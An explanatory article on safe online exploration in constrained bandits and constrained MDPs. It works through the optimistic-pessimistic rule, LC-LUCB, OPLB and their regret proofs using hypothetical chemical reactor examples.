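# Optimism for reward and pessimism for constraints in safe online exploration

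## What must a learner do when it does not know where the safe region ends?

Safe online exploration is the study of how a controller can improve itself on a running system by trying new actions without crossing certain limits. The limits may be known, but the controller does not know which actions reach them. One family of machine learning algorithms handles this by estimating an untried action's reward optimistically and its safety pessimistically.

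Suppose a hypothetical chemical reactor runs at a steady feed rate. More feed yields more product per hour but also more heat. The temperature must stay at or below 350 °C, and it averages 340 °C at the present feed rate. Each extra percent of feed will raise the temperature by an unknown amount. The software that sets the feed could leave it unchanged forever and forgo the extra product, or it could increase the feed to learn how much the temperature rises.

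### The basic terms

The simplest formal version of this problem is a bandit. The name comes from the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one action and sees a noisy result for that action only, and nothing it does in one round changes the conditions of the next. In the constrained version every action returns two numbers: a reward, which the learner maximises, and a cost, which must stay at or below a known limit $\tau$. Here the action is the feed rate, the reward is the profit and the cost is the temperature. (A real reactor only behaves like a bandit if it has time to settle after each change.)

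When actions have after-effects, the learner chooses among policies, which are rules that set the action, or the probability of each action, for every state of the system. An episode is one run of a fixed number of steps under a policy, such as a single batch from charging to discharge. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has a reward to maximise and a limit on expected total cost. In a bandit, a policy is just a single action or a probability distribution over actions.

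Regret is the price of learning: the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always using the best action that is truly safe. Write $r(x)$ for the true mean reward of action $x$, $x_t$ for the action in round $t$, and $x^*$ for the best safe action. Then after $T$ rounds

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r(x^*)-r(x_t)\bigr).$$

A good learner has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, typically like $\sqrt{T}$, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

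For violations there are two measures, and they can disagree badly. Write $c(x)$ for the true mean cost, and $[a]_+$ for $a$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

$$\text{net violation}=\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(c(x_t)-\tau\bigr)\Bigr]_+ ,\qquad \text{positive-part violation}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[c(x_t)-\tau\bigr]_+ .$$

Net violation lets safe rounds cancel unsafe ones, while positive-part violation adds up only the excesses. If a reactor with a limit of 350 °C alternates between 345 °C and 355 °C, after 1,000 rounds its net violation is zero and its positive-part violation is 2,500 degrees. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* that driving overly carefully later does not make up for earlier crashes. According to *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), if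 positive-part violation grows slowly, so does net violation, but net violation can be zero while positive-part violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Regret has the same weakness, because an unsafe episode can earn more than the best safe policy and so offset losses from other episodes. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) reports this cancellation in experiments with standard algorithms, whose regret could grow linearly when gains were not allowed to offset losses. The choice between the two measures of violation matters only for methods that tolerate some violations, because a learner that never crosses the limit scores zero on both.

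The learner sees only noisy samples of $r$ and $c$. It uses them to build a confidence set, which is a set of models that, with a stated probability, contains the true one in all rounds at once. The guarantee has to cover all rounds together because a set that is right with 99% probability in each separate round will be wrong in ten rounds out of 1,000 on average, and one wrong round may be enough to damage a reactor. The failure probability, $\delta$, is the chance, fixed in advance, that the confidence set excludes the true model in some round, in which case the safety guarantee no longer holds. "Safe" in this literature therefore means safe in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$.

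### Three readings of one limit

The constraint "the temperature must not exceed 350 °C" can mean at least three things, and an algorithm that guarantees one may not guarantee another.

The constraint can limit the mean cost of each action. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) requires $c(x_t)\le\tau$ in every round, with high probability. If the limit is 350 °C, a feed rate that produces an average temperature of 349 °C is allowed, even if single readings sometimes go above 350 °C. An earlier paper by the same three researchers and Heinrich Jiang, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), uses a looser limit, which applies to the mean cost across all actions, weighted by the probabilities with which the learner chooses them. This allows a coin toss between feed rates that average 340 °C and 358 °C, because the overall mean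 is 349 °C, although the second feed rate is too hot. The researchers adopted the looser form because it allows more reward, but an engineer would want to know which form a guarantee refers to.

It can be a limit on expected total cost over an episode, as in a CMDP:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}c(s_h,a_h)\Bigr]\le\tau ,$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the action at step $h$ of $H$. This suits quantities that add up, such as emissions per batch or minutes spent above a threshold. It suits a peak temperature poorly. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object that a small expected total can still contain a very large cost at one step, if cheap steps elsewhere in the episode offset it.

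The constraint can also limit the actual value at every step, regardless of noise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write this as $\mathbb{P}[c(s_h,a_h)\le\tau]=1$ for every step $h$, one of seven common formulations they list in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such limits as significantly harder to handle than cumulative ones and adds that designers often enforce them with a separate mechanism, such as a filter that overrides unsafe actions.

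If a temperature never exceeds 350 °C, its mean cannot exceed 350 °C either, so a limit at every moment implies the same limit on the mean. However, the mean can stay within the limit while the temperature sometimes exceeds it. This difference matters for equipment such as a relief valve, which responds to the current pressure in a vessel, not the mean pressure. The theorems that founded the optimistic-pessimistic approach concern means and expected totals rather than limits at every moment.

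These constraints differ from the total-budget limit in knapsack bandits, where each action uses up part of a single stock and an action can use a lot of it without violating the limit.

### Why the learner needs somewhere safe to start

Suppose the software knows the limit of 350 °C but nothing about how this reactor heats up. Whatever feed rate it tries first could overheat the reactor, and it has no data yet to rule that out. It therefore cannot guarantee safety in the first round, and a better algorithm would not help, because it would have no data either. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, admit that without prior knowledge "we do not even know where to start our exploration", and Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for a limit that holds from the first round. Xiong and colleagues study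 a learner that starts with no known safe actions, and prove that in the worst case its total violation must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

So the theory assumes a safe starting action (or policy), meaning one known before learning to be strictly within the limit. An action exactly on the limit would leave no room to try anything else. The current operating point is the natural candidate. If its mean cost is $c_0$, the safety gap is $\tau-c_0$, which is 10 °C in the reactor. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, use a minimum reward as the safety limit and describe the corresponding slack as an "exploration budget". Their learner blends the known action with an exploratory one, and can give the exploratory action more weight when there is more slack.

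The assumption is less demanding than it looks in one respect, because the learner does not need to know $c_0$ exactly. Pacchiano and colleagues let it first repeat the safe action until it has a cautious estimate of the gap, and only then explore.

Prior knowledge can also come in by another door. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, do not name a starting action. They assume that costs are linear in the action, that doing nothing costs nothing, and that the unknown coefficients are no larger than a known bound. Every sufficiently small action is then safe under every model the bound permits. This is still a safe starting set, only derived from a bound instead of from operating experience, and it is as reliable as the bound. (Readers of that paper should know that its "safety gap" is a different distance, from the limit to the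 cost of the best safe action.)

Besides a starting point, the learner needs an assumption about how the results of different actions are related. Without that assumption, data collected at 340 °C would not help it predict the effect of a slightly higher feed rate. Sui and colleagues assume that similar decisions have similar results, while the linear bandit methods assume a straight-line response.

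### Two rules that fail

Suppose the reactor's data so far leave these ranges open:

| Feed rate | Daily profit | Mean temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 49 to 51 | 339 to 341 °C |
| 4% higher | 45 to 60 | 342 to 349 °C |
| 10% higher | 40 to 75 | 344 to 358 °C |

Optimism means scoring an action by the highest reward that the data still allow. This works very well in ordinary bandits, because trying an action with a high score either earns a high reward or produces data that lower the score. Here the optimistic learner picks the 10% increase because its reward could be 75, and the score doesn't take temperature into account. Optimism also favors actions the learner knows little about, which are the ones most likely to have an unexpectedly high cost.

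Sui and colleagues saw this in experiments where the reward itself had to stay above a floor. In one, they replayed film ratings from a public data set, starting one user from *Return of the Jedi*. The ordinary optimistic algorithm recommended a film below the floor on its fourth attempt. It also quickly fell below the floor on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, whereas the two methods limited to choices certified as safe rarely did.

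A learner that is pessimistic about both safety and reward stays safe here, but it never leaves the present rate. Pessimism about safety means judging an action by the highest cost that the data still allow. This sensibly rules out the 10% increase (358 °C) and keeps the 4% increase (349 °C). Pessimism about reward means ranking actions by the lowest reward the data allow, which puts the present rate ahead of the 4% increase by 49 to 45. Another day at the present rate teaches the learner almost nothing about the 4% increase, so it makes the same choice the next day.

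The combined rule uses pessimistic estimates of temperature and optimistic estimates of profit. The certified set contains the actions whose highest plausible temperature is within the limit, here the present feed rate and the 4% increase. Profit could be as high as 60 with the increase and 51 at the present rate, so the learner tries the increase. The result narrows the ranges for both temperature and profit, and a slightly higher feed rate may then qualify.

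*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the optimism is needed. The researchers varied the strength of optimism in their algorithm, SOOPER. The agent did not explore enough to enlarge the safe region when optimism was too weak, and it lost reward to needless exploration when optimism was too strong, though this loss faded over longer runs. Separately, increasing pessimism made the algorithm keep its limits more reliably.

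### Where the combined rule came from

SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm of Sui and colleagues, models the unknown response with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It starts from points known to be safe and samples only points it has certified as safe. Among the certified points that might have the highest reward or might expand the certified set, it picks the most uncertain. The paper compares SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which combines optimism for reward with pessimism for constraints by picking the certified point with the highest optimistic reward. Safe-UCB did slightly worse because it sometimes ignored low-reward points at the edge of the certified set that would have opened up better ones, and got stuck.

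In 2019, Amani and colleagues studied linear bandits and combined caution about the constraint with optimism about the objective. Their learner spends an initial period playing random actions from the small set it knows to be safe. Pacchiano and colleagues, in a 2020 preprint published in 2021, removed that period by making the optimism stronger than the pessimism by a factor that depends on the safety gap. The regret of their algorithm, which they called an optimistic-pessimistic bandit, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ divided by the gap.

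In the same year, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) extended the rule from constrained bandits to reinforcement learning, where actions also affect what happens later. Their paper, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, calls the rule "optimistic pessimism in the face of uncertainty". Earlier algorithms for CMDPs had kept regret to the order of $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes but let violations grow at that rate too. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner that knows a strictly safe policy has regret of the same order in $K$ and no violations.

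Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, still begin from a known policy strictly within its limits, but they reduce the penalty for a narrow safety gap. Their learner first searches safely for a policy with a wider gap and then explores from there, so the original policy's gap affects only a part of the regret that does not grow with time.

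## How does the rule pick each action?

The rule is easiest to follow when reward and cost are linear, meaning that each changes by a fixed amount per unit change in the action. Pacchiano and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this case, Linear Constraint Linear UCB, or LC-LUCB (UCB stands for upper confidence bound, the usual name for an optimistic score). In each round, the algorithm estimates the two linear relationships, calculates how wrong the estimates could be, and uses both to apply the combined rule.

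A second hypothetical reactor has a single adjustable setting, and $x$ is the change in its setpoint from today's value. At $x=0$ the reactor averages 170 °C, which the operators know from long experience, and the limit is 180 °C. Each unit of $x$ raises the mean by 5 °C, but the learner is given only an upper bound of 10 °C per unit on this slope. Single readings scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and profit rises with $x$. If the learner were given the true slope, it would immediately choose $x=2$, where the mean is exactly 180 °C.

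### One round of LC-LUCB

In general an action is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, one for each setting or other feature that affects the outcome. It helps to measure actions from the safe starting action and costs from its known cost $c_0$. The safe action then sits at $x=0$ with a cost of zero, and the limit becomes the safety gap $\tau-c_0$, which is 10 °C in the reactor. (The published algorithm keeps the original coordinates. It splits each action into a part along the safe action, whose cost it already knows, and a part at right angles, whose cost it has to estimate. In the reactor both descriptions lead to the same sums.)

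At the start of round $t$ the learner has $t-1$ past actions $x_s$ with their observed costs $c_s$ and rewards $r_s$. It fits the costs by regularised least squares:

$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}x_s x_s^{\top},\qquad \hat\mu_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}c_s x_s .$$

$\hat\mu_t$ is the estimated cost per unit of each feature. The same formula with rewards in place of costs gives the reward estimate $\hat\theta_t$. The formula is ordinary least-squares line fitting with an added positive constant $\lambda$, which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero and lets the formula work before there are any data. The matrix $V_t$ measures how much the learner has explored in each direction. When there is only one setting to choose, $V_t$ is $\lambda$ plus the sum of the squares of the values tried so far.

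Next the learner draws a confidence set around the estimate:

$$\mathcal C_t=\bigl\{\mu:\ \|\mu-\hat\mu_t\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t\bigr\},\qquad \|v\|_{V}=\sqrt{v^{\top}Vv}.$$

This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in directions with little. Its overall size depends on the confidence multiplier,

$$\beta_t=R\sqrt{d\,\log\frac{1+(t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S ,$$

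where the logarithm is the natural one and

- $R$ is a bound on the noise. Large errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$, a property called sub-Gaussian noise.
- $d$ is the number of features whose effect the learner has to estimate.
- $t-1$ is the number of readings so far and $L$ is the length of the longest action available. Together they cap the amount of information that the readings could contain.
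- $\delta$ is the failure probability.
- $S$ is an upper bound on the length of the true coefficient vector. The term $\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$ makes up for the pull towards zero.

Someone has to supply $R$, $L$ and $S$ before learning starts, and if the value for $R$ or $S$ is too small, the guarantee no longer follows.

The formula comes from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). A textbook confidence ellipsoid assumes that all actions were fixed in advance, so it does not apply to a bandit learner, which chooses each action using earlier noisy readings. The paper's proof uses a quantity that compares the accumulated noise with the accumulated data. However the learner chooses its actions, the expected value of this quantity never exceeds 1, so it has at most a $\delta$ chance of exceeding $1/\delta$. The proof covers every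 round at once by applying this bound at the first round in which the ellipsoid does not contain the true parameter, if there is one.

A sharper version of the radius appears in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), by the same three researchers. It replaces the square-root term with

$$R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}$$

and so depends on the data that the learner actually collected instead of the most that it could have collected. The shorter formula follows from this one when there are at least two features. With a single feature it does not, because the sharper version contains $2\log(1/\delta)$ and the shorter one only $\log(1/\delta)$.

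The reactor has a single feature, so we use the sharper version. With $\lambda=0.01$, $S=10$ and $\delta=1\%$, it gives a multiplier of 4.9 after four readings at $x=1$ and 5.7 after a thousand readings near $x=2$. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.01% raises the multiplier after four readings only to 5.9. The multiplier therefore grows very slowly with both the number of readings and the confidence level.

With the ellipsoid in hand, the pessimistic cost of an action is the highest cost that any $\mu$ in the set would give it. This has a simple closed form:

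$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal C_t}\langle x,\mu\rangle=\langle x,\hat\mu_t\rangle+\beta_t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

The first term is the estimated cost. The second is the half-width of the band around it, which is large when the learner has few readings in the direction of $x$. The certified set contains every action whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau-c_0$. It always includes the safe action, so the learner always has an action to play. If a plant has several limits, such as one on temperature and one on pressure, the learner estimates each cost separately and certifies only actions that pass the test for every limit.

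The optimistic reward has the same form, $\langle x,\hat\theta_t\rangle+\alpha_r\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. The factor $\alpha_r\ge 1$ enlarges the uncertainty bonus, which is required for the regret proof because the certified set may exclude the best action. LC-LUCB plays the certified action with the highest optimistic reward, then observes a reward and a cost.

The same uncertainty term appears in both scores, so an unfamiliar direction makes an action look both more rewarding and more dangerous. The learner therefore moves towards unfamiliar actions only as far as the edge of the certified set. If the reward ellipsoid does not contain the true reward parameter, the plant may lose profit, but it can exceed the limit only if the cost ellipsoid does not contain the true cost parameter. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, split $\delta$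 evenly between the two ellipsoids.

### The reactor, step by step

The learner can take its first readings at $x=1$, which is safe before it has any data because the slope is at most 10 °C per unit, so $x=1$ adds at most 10 °C. Amani and colleagues use the same argument to start their learner, and Hutchinson and colleagues use it in every round. With the constants above, the ellipsoid alone would certify only actions up to about $x=0.25$ at the start, because its radius includes an allowance for noise even when there are no readings.

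Now set the multiplier at 3, to keep the numbers round, and ignore $\lambda$, which is too small to matter here. With one setting, the learner can certify every $x$ up to

$$x_{\max}=\frac{10}{\hat\mu+3/\sqrt{V}},$$

where $V$ is the sum of the squares of the settings tried. Suppose also, for illustration, that each slope estimate happens to equal the true 5 °C. Four readings at $x=1$ give $V=4$, so the slope could be as high as $5+3/2=6.5$, and $10/6.5=1.54$. Because profit rises with $x$, the optimistic reward is highest at the edge of the certified set, and the learner goes there next. LC-LUCB would recalculate after every reading, but taking them in fours shows the pattern:

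| Readings | $V$ | $3/\sqrt V$ | Highest plausible slope | Certified up to | True mean there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at $x=1$ | 4.0 | 1.50 | 6.50 | 1.54 | 177.7 °C |
| 4 more at 1.54 | 4.0 + 4 × 1.54² = 13.5 | 0.82 | 5.82 | 1.72 | 178.6 °C |
| 4 more at 1.72 | 13.5 + 4 × 1.72² = 25.3 | 0.60 | 5.60 | 1.79 | 178.9 °C |

Readings at larger $x$ add more to $V$, because the same 1 °C of noise matters less when the temperature has risen further. A reading at $x=1.72$ adds about 3, compared with 1 at $x=1$. Progress still slows near the true edge at 2.0. With the multiplier held at 3, the learner needs about 40 readings in total to certify 1.9 and about 3,600 to certify 1.99. It never certifies 2.0, although that is the best safe setting.

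In practice, the estimated slope will differ from the true one. After four readings at $x=1$, the estimate has a standard error of 0.5, so in this one-dimensional case the multiplier is a number of standard errors. Suppose the estimate is 4, which is two standard errors too low. The highest plausible slope would then be 5.5, and the learner would certify settings up to 1.82, where the true mean is 179.1 °C, still within the limit. The learner would certify a setting that is too hot only if the estimate were below 3.5, more than three standard errors too low.

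A multiplier of 6 would tolerate an error twice as large, but the learner would advance more slowly. After the same four readings, the highest plausible slope would be $5+6/2=8$, which limits the learner to actions up to $10/8=1.25$. Four more readings at 1.25 would raise this limit to 1.45, still below the limit the smaller multiplier gave after the first four.

The limit here applies to the mean temperature. If the noise is normally distributed, about one reading in seven at $x=1.79$ will be above 180 °C. This is harmless if the noise comes from the thermometer, but if it comes from the reactor, the reactor really is above 180 °C that often. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the realised cost in each round instead of its mean.

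Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) also limit the mean cost in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*. They point out that the cost can be a yes-or-no failure signal, so that limiting its mean limits the probability of failure. That would suit an operator who wants at most 1% of readings above 180 °C. But the probability of a reading above 180 °C does not rise in a straight line with the setpoint, so the linear model would fit it badly.

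### Why safe readings must carry over to untried actions

The reactor's learner could move from $x=1$ to 1.54 because it learned the slope from readings at one setting and could use it to predict the temperature at the others. To make this work in general, Pacchiano and colleagues require the set of available actions to be star-convex around the safe action, meaning that for every available action, all the points on the straight line between it and the safe action must be available too. Any convex set, such as a disc or a box, meets this condition. A starfish shape with the safe action in the middle also meets it, although it is not convex.

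The condition helps when an action is truly safe but its pessimistic cost is still too high. On the line from that action back to the safe action, the pessimistic cost falls in proportion to the distance, so the learner can certify part of the line. The certified fraction is the safety gap divided by the action's pessimistic cost. In the reactor, after four readings, $x=2$ has a pessimistic cost of 13 °C against a gap of 10 °C, so the learner can go 10/13 of the way to $x=2$, which is the 1.54 found above. Readings taken there measure the cost in the same direction as the excluded action, so they lower its pessimistic cost and lengthen the certified part.

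The straight lines also make computation easier. According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025), finding the certified action with the highest optimistic reward is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. LC-LUCB avoids this difficulty when the action set consists of finitely many lines running out from the safe action. It searches each line for the last certified point. The optimistic reward is convex, so its maximum on the certified part of each line is at one of the two ends, and the learner needs to compare only those ends.

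Pacchiano and colleagues tested this in simulation on sets of ten such lines. LC-LUCB stayed within the limit and had lower regret than an earlier algorithm that draws a plausible reward at random instead of taking the highest. A tighter limit made learning harder. The results are averages over ten runs in simulations that were truly linear, so they test the mathematics more than how well it fits a real plant.

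Other algorithms use the lines even more directly. Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm first picks a target using optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, which sets the direction from the safe action. It then moves back from the target towards the safe action until the pessimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit.

In other problems, the safe actions form separate regions. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car at an intersection that can either creep forward and let the traffic pass or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it. Anything in between would cause a collision, so no series of small, safe steps leads from one option to the other.

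A local condition replaces star-convexity. All actions in a small ball around the safe one must be available, and from any action whose cost is close to the limit, a short stretch of the line back towards the safe action must be available too. The learner first samples at random near the safe action until it knows the costs well enough, and only then becomes optimistic. This still relies on linearity in the features, because the learner has to predict the cost of accelerating from readings taken in the creeping mode.

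In the extreme case, data on one action give no information about the others, as might happen if the operators were choosing between several catalysts. The bandit literature calls such options separate arms. Pacchiano and colleagues note that no learner can solve the high-probability version of the problem here, because the only way to find out whether an arm stays within the limit is to try it, and the trial may break the limit.

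The formulas lead to the same conclusion. If each arm has its own feature, then however often the learner plays the safe arm, the estimated cost of an untried arm stays at zero and its uncertainty term stays at $\beta_t/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Since $\beta_t$ is at least $\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$, the pessimistic cost of the untried arm is at least $S$. The learner can therefore certify the arm only if $S$ is within the limit, in which case it already knew that every arm was safe.

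### Randomising when the limit need hold only in expectation

Pacchiano and colleagues had already found a way to explore separate arms, but with a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit) uses the looser limit, on the mean cost across all actions. In each round it chooses a policy, which gives each action a probability, and draws an action at random from it. Otherwise it follows the same steps as LC-LUCB, with the policy's average action in place of $x$. It certifies the policies whose pessimistic expected cost is within the limit and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward.

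The learner can explore from the first round by mixing an untried action with one known to be safe. Suppose the present catalyst averages 170 °C, the limit is 180 °C, and the operators know that an untried catalyst cannot average more than 200 °C. A policy that uses the new catalyst with probability $p$ has an expected temperature of at most $170(1-p)+200p$, which stays within the limit when $p$ is at most one third. If the new catalyst's readings are cooler than this worst case, its pessimistic cost falls and the learner may use it more often.

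For a finite number of arms, Pacchiano and colleagues set the probability of playing each arm by solving a small linear programme. It maximises the average optimistic reward, subject to the average pessimistic cost being within the limit and the probabilities adding up to one. With only these two conditions, there is always a solution that uses at most two arms. A solution that mixes two arms typically pairs one whose pessimistic cost is within the limit with one that has a higher optimistic reward but a pessimistic cost above the limit.

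For a plant this is a much weaker guarantee. The policy could use the new catalyst in a third of all runs and still count as safe, even if the catalyst's true average were 200 °C, 20 °C above the limit. This can continue even after the learner knows the costs. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two arms. One has a reward of 1/2 and no risk, and the other has a reward of 1 and a risk of 1. If the limit on mean risk is 0.1, the best policy plays the risky arm 10% of the time forever, and any learner with low regret has to do nearly the same. They compare this to a drug trial that alternates between useless placebos and harmful doses, where the average dose may be acceptable but some patients still receive harmful ones.

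*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) makes a related criticism. Zero-violation guarantees that rely on a safe fallback generally assume a known bound on the violation in any one step and a known amount of slack in the fallback. Together, these assumptions let the learner explore aggressively with some known probability. In the catalyst example, the 200 °C ceiling and the 10 °C gap fixed that probability at one third. If a single bad run could destroy the reactor, the calculation would have no meaningful ceiling to use.

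Under a linear model, the looser limit allows extra reward only when there are gaps between the options. In the reactor, tossing a fair coin to choose between $x=0$ and $x=4$ gives the same expected temperature and profit as running steadily at $x=2$, but half the time it holds the reactor at an average of 190 °C. If a setting can vary continuously, the plant can use the average setting itself and keep the stronger guarantee. Randomising can increase reward only for choices such as catalysts, which have no average setting.

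## Why does the rule still learn when it has ruled out the best action?

LC-LUCB never certifies the reactor's best safe setting, $x=2$, because the true mean cost there is exactly at the limit and any remaining uncertainty puts the pessimistic cost above the limit. This will happen often because, when rewards are linear, moving further in a direction that raises the reward keeps raising it, so the best safe action lies wherever a limit stops the movement.

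The standard proof that optimism works assumes that the learner can play the best action in every round. Here the learner may never be able to play it. Its regret still grows only like $\sqrt T$ because the factor $\alpha_r$ in the reward score enlarges the uncertainty bonus enough to make up for the missing action.

### Where the usual proof fails

Write $U_t(x)$ for the optimistic reward of action $x$ in round $t$. The loss in one round splits into two parts:

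$$r(x^*)-r(x_t)=\underbrace{\bigl[r(x^*)-U_t(x_t)\bigr]}_{\text{first part}}+\underbrace{\bigl[U_t(x_t)-r(x_t)\bigr]}_{\text{second part}} .$$

The second part is the amount by which the learner overestimated the action it played. It shrinks because playing an action produces data about it. With a single feature and repeated readings at $x=1$, the half-width of the band falls like $1/\sqrt t$, and these half-widths add up to about $2\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. With $d$ features there are more directions to learn, and the general result is

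$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le\sqrt{2Td\,\log\bigl(1+TL^2/\lambda\bigr)} ,$$

provided that $\lambda$ is at least 1 and at least $L^2$.

In an ordinary bandit, the first part is never positive, because the learner plays the action with the highest score, so $U_t(x_t)\ge U_t(x^*)$, and the score of the best action is at least its true reward. With an unknown constraint, $x^*$ may be outside the certified set. The learner then leaves it out of the comparison, and $U_t(x_t)$ can be less than $U_t(x^*)$. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

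This loss can go on forever. Put the reactor's temperatures on a scale from 0 to 1, with 100 °C as 0 and 200 °C as 1. The present setting has a mean cost of 0.7, the limit is 0.8 and the safety gap is 0.1. Suppose that the present setting earns 0.5 and $x=2$ would earn 0.9, and that the half-width at $x=2$ is 0.03 for both cost and reward. (This is the 3 °C from the earlier example, after four readings.)

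In the worst case, the learner overestimates the cost at $x=2$ by a full half-width, which makes its pessimistic cost 0.86. The learner can then go only 0.10/0.16 = 5/8 of the way to $x=2$, where the true reward is 0.75. If it also underestimates the reward by a full half-width, an ordinary bonus only brings the score back to 0.75.

Now suppose the plant has a second adjustment that safely earns 0.8 and that the learner has already measured thoroughly. The learner will choose the second adjustment every round, losing 0.1 each time and learning nothing more about the first. The slow growth of the confidence multiplier over time does not help, because a wider band also shrinks the certified set.

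Sui and colleagues' Safe-UCB got stuck in much the same way. In one simulation by Amani and colleagues, an optimistic learner with an ordinary bonus had much worse regret when it skipped an initial period of random exploration.

### How a larger bonus makes up the loss

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that all mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. Let $r_0$ be the mean reward of the safe starting action. Any other action's mean reward can exceed $r_0$ by at most $1-r_0$. The safety gap is $\tau-c_0$, as before.

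The proof compares the learner's choice with a blend of the best action and the safe one. If we measure cost and reward from the safe action, the band at the best action has the same half-width for both, which we call $w$.

1. **Blend until certified.** Take $\gamma x^*+(1-\gamma)x_0$, where $x_0$ is the safe action, and choose the largest $\gamma$ for which the blend is in the certified set. Star-convexity guarantees that this blend is an available action.
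2. **Bound the weight from below.** The true cost of $x^*$ is at most $\tau$. The estimate can be too high by $w$, and pessimism adds another $w$, so the pessimistic cost is at most $\tau+2w$. The pessimistic cost of the blend rises in a straight line from $c_0$ as $\gamma$ grows, which gives

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2w}.$$

3. **Count the reward lost.** The blend earns less than the best action by $(1-\gamma)\,(r(x^*)-r_0)$.
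4. **Count the bonus gained.** The half-width at the blend is $\gamma w$, and its bonus is $\alpha_r\gamma w$. Estimation error can cancel at most $\gamma w$ of this, so at least $(\alpha_r-1)\gamma w$ is left.

The score of the blend is at least $r(x^*)$ if the bonus in step 4 covers the loss in step 3. By step 2, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is at most $2w/(\tau-c_0)$, so $w$ appears on both sides and cancels. The condition that remains is

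$$\alpha_r\ \ge\ 1+\frac{2\,(r(x^*)-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

The value of $r(x^*)$ is unknown but at most 1, so $\alpha_r=1+2(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ is always large enough. When estimates for the best action are uncertain, the blend has a much lower reward than that action but also gets a large bonus. The shortfall and the bonus shrink together as data come in, so one fixed factor is enough for every round.

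The learner does not need to compute the blend, which would require knowing $x^*$. The blend is in the certified set, and the learner plays the certified action with the highest score, so that action's score is also at least $r(x^*)$. So the first part of the loss is again never positive.

In the example, the factor is $1+2\times0.5/0.1=11$. This raises the score of the point five eighths of the way to $x=2$ from 0.75 to at least $0.75+0.625\times10\times0.03=0.94$, which is above the second adjustment's 0.8. The learner therefore tries that point, and the new readings narrow the band at $x=2$, so the learner can go further next time. When the reactor has one setting, as in the earlier example, the factor makes no difference because the optimistic reward is already highest at the edge of the certified set.

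The certified set uses the ordinary band for cost, so $\alpha_r$ does not affect safety. Setting $\alpha_r$ too small can reduce reward, and setting it too large makes the learner explore more than it needs to.

The same argument works for a looser limit that applies only to a policy's mean cost across its actions. The blend is then a random choice between two policies, which is always possible, so the proof no longer needs star-convexity.

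### What the learner pays for it

The larger bonus also increases the second part of the loss, because the score of a played action can now exceed its true reward by up to $\alpha_r+1$ half-widths. Adding these up gives, with high probability,

$$R_T\le(\alpha_r+1)\,\beta_T\sqrt{2Td\,\log\bigl(1+TL^2/\lambda\bigr)} .$$

(The published theorem has $\alpha_r$ instead of $\alpha_r+1$, which leaves out the error of the estimate itself. Hutchinson and colleagues include it when they restate the bound.) Since $\beta_T$ grows like $\sqrt d$, the regret is of order

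$$\Bigl(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Bigr)\,d\sqrt T ,$$

ignoring logarithms. Ordinary linear bandits have regret of order $d\sqrt T$, so the ratio $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$ measures what the constraint adds. The larger the ratio, the harder the problem. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the theorem is clear.)

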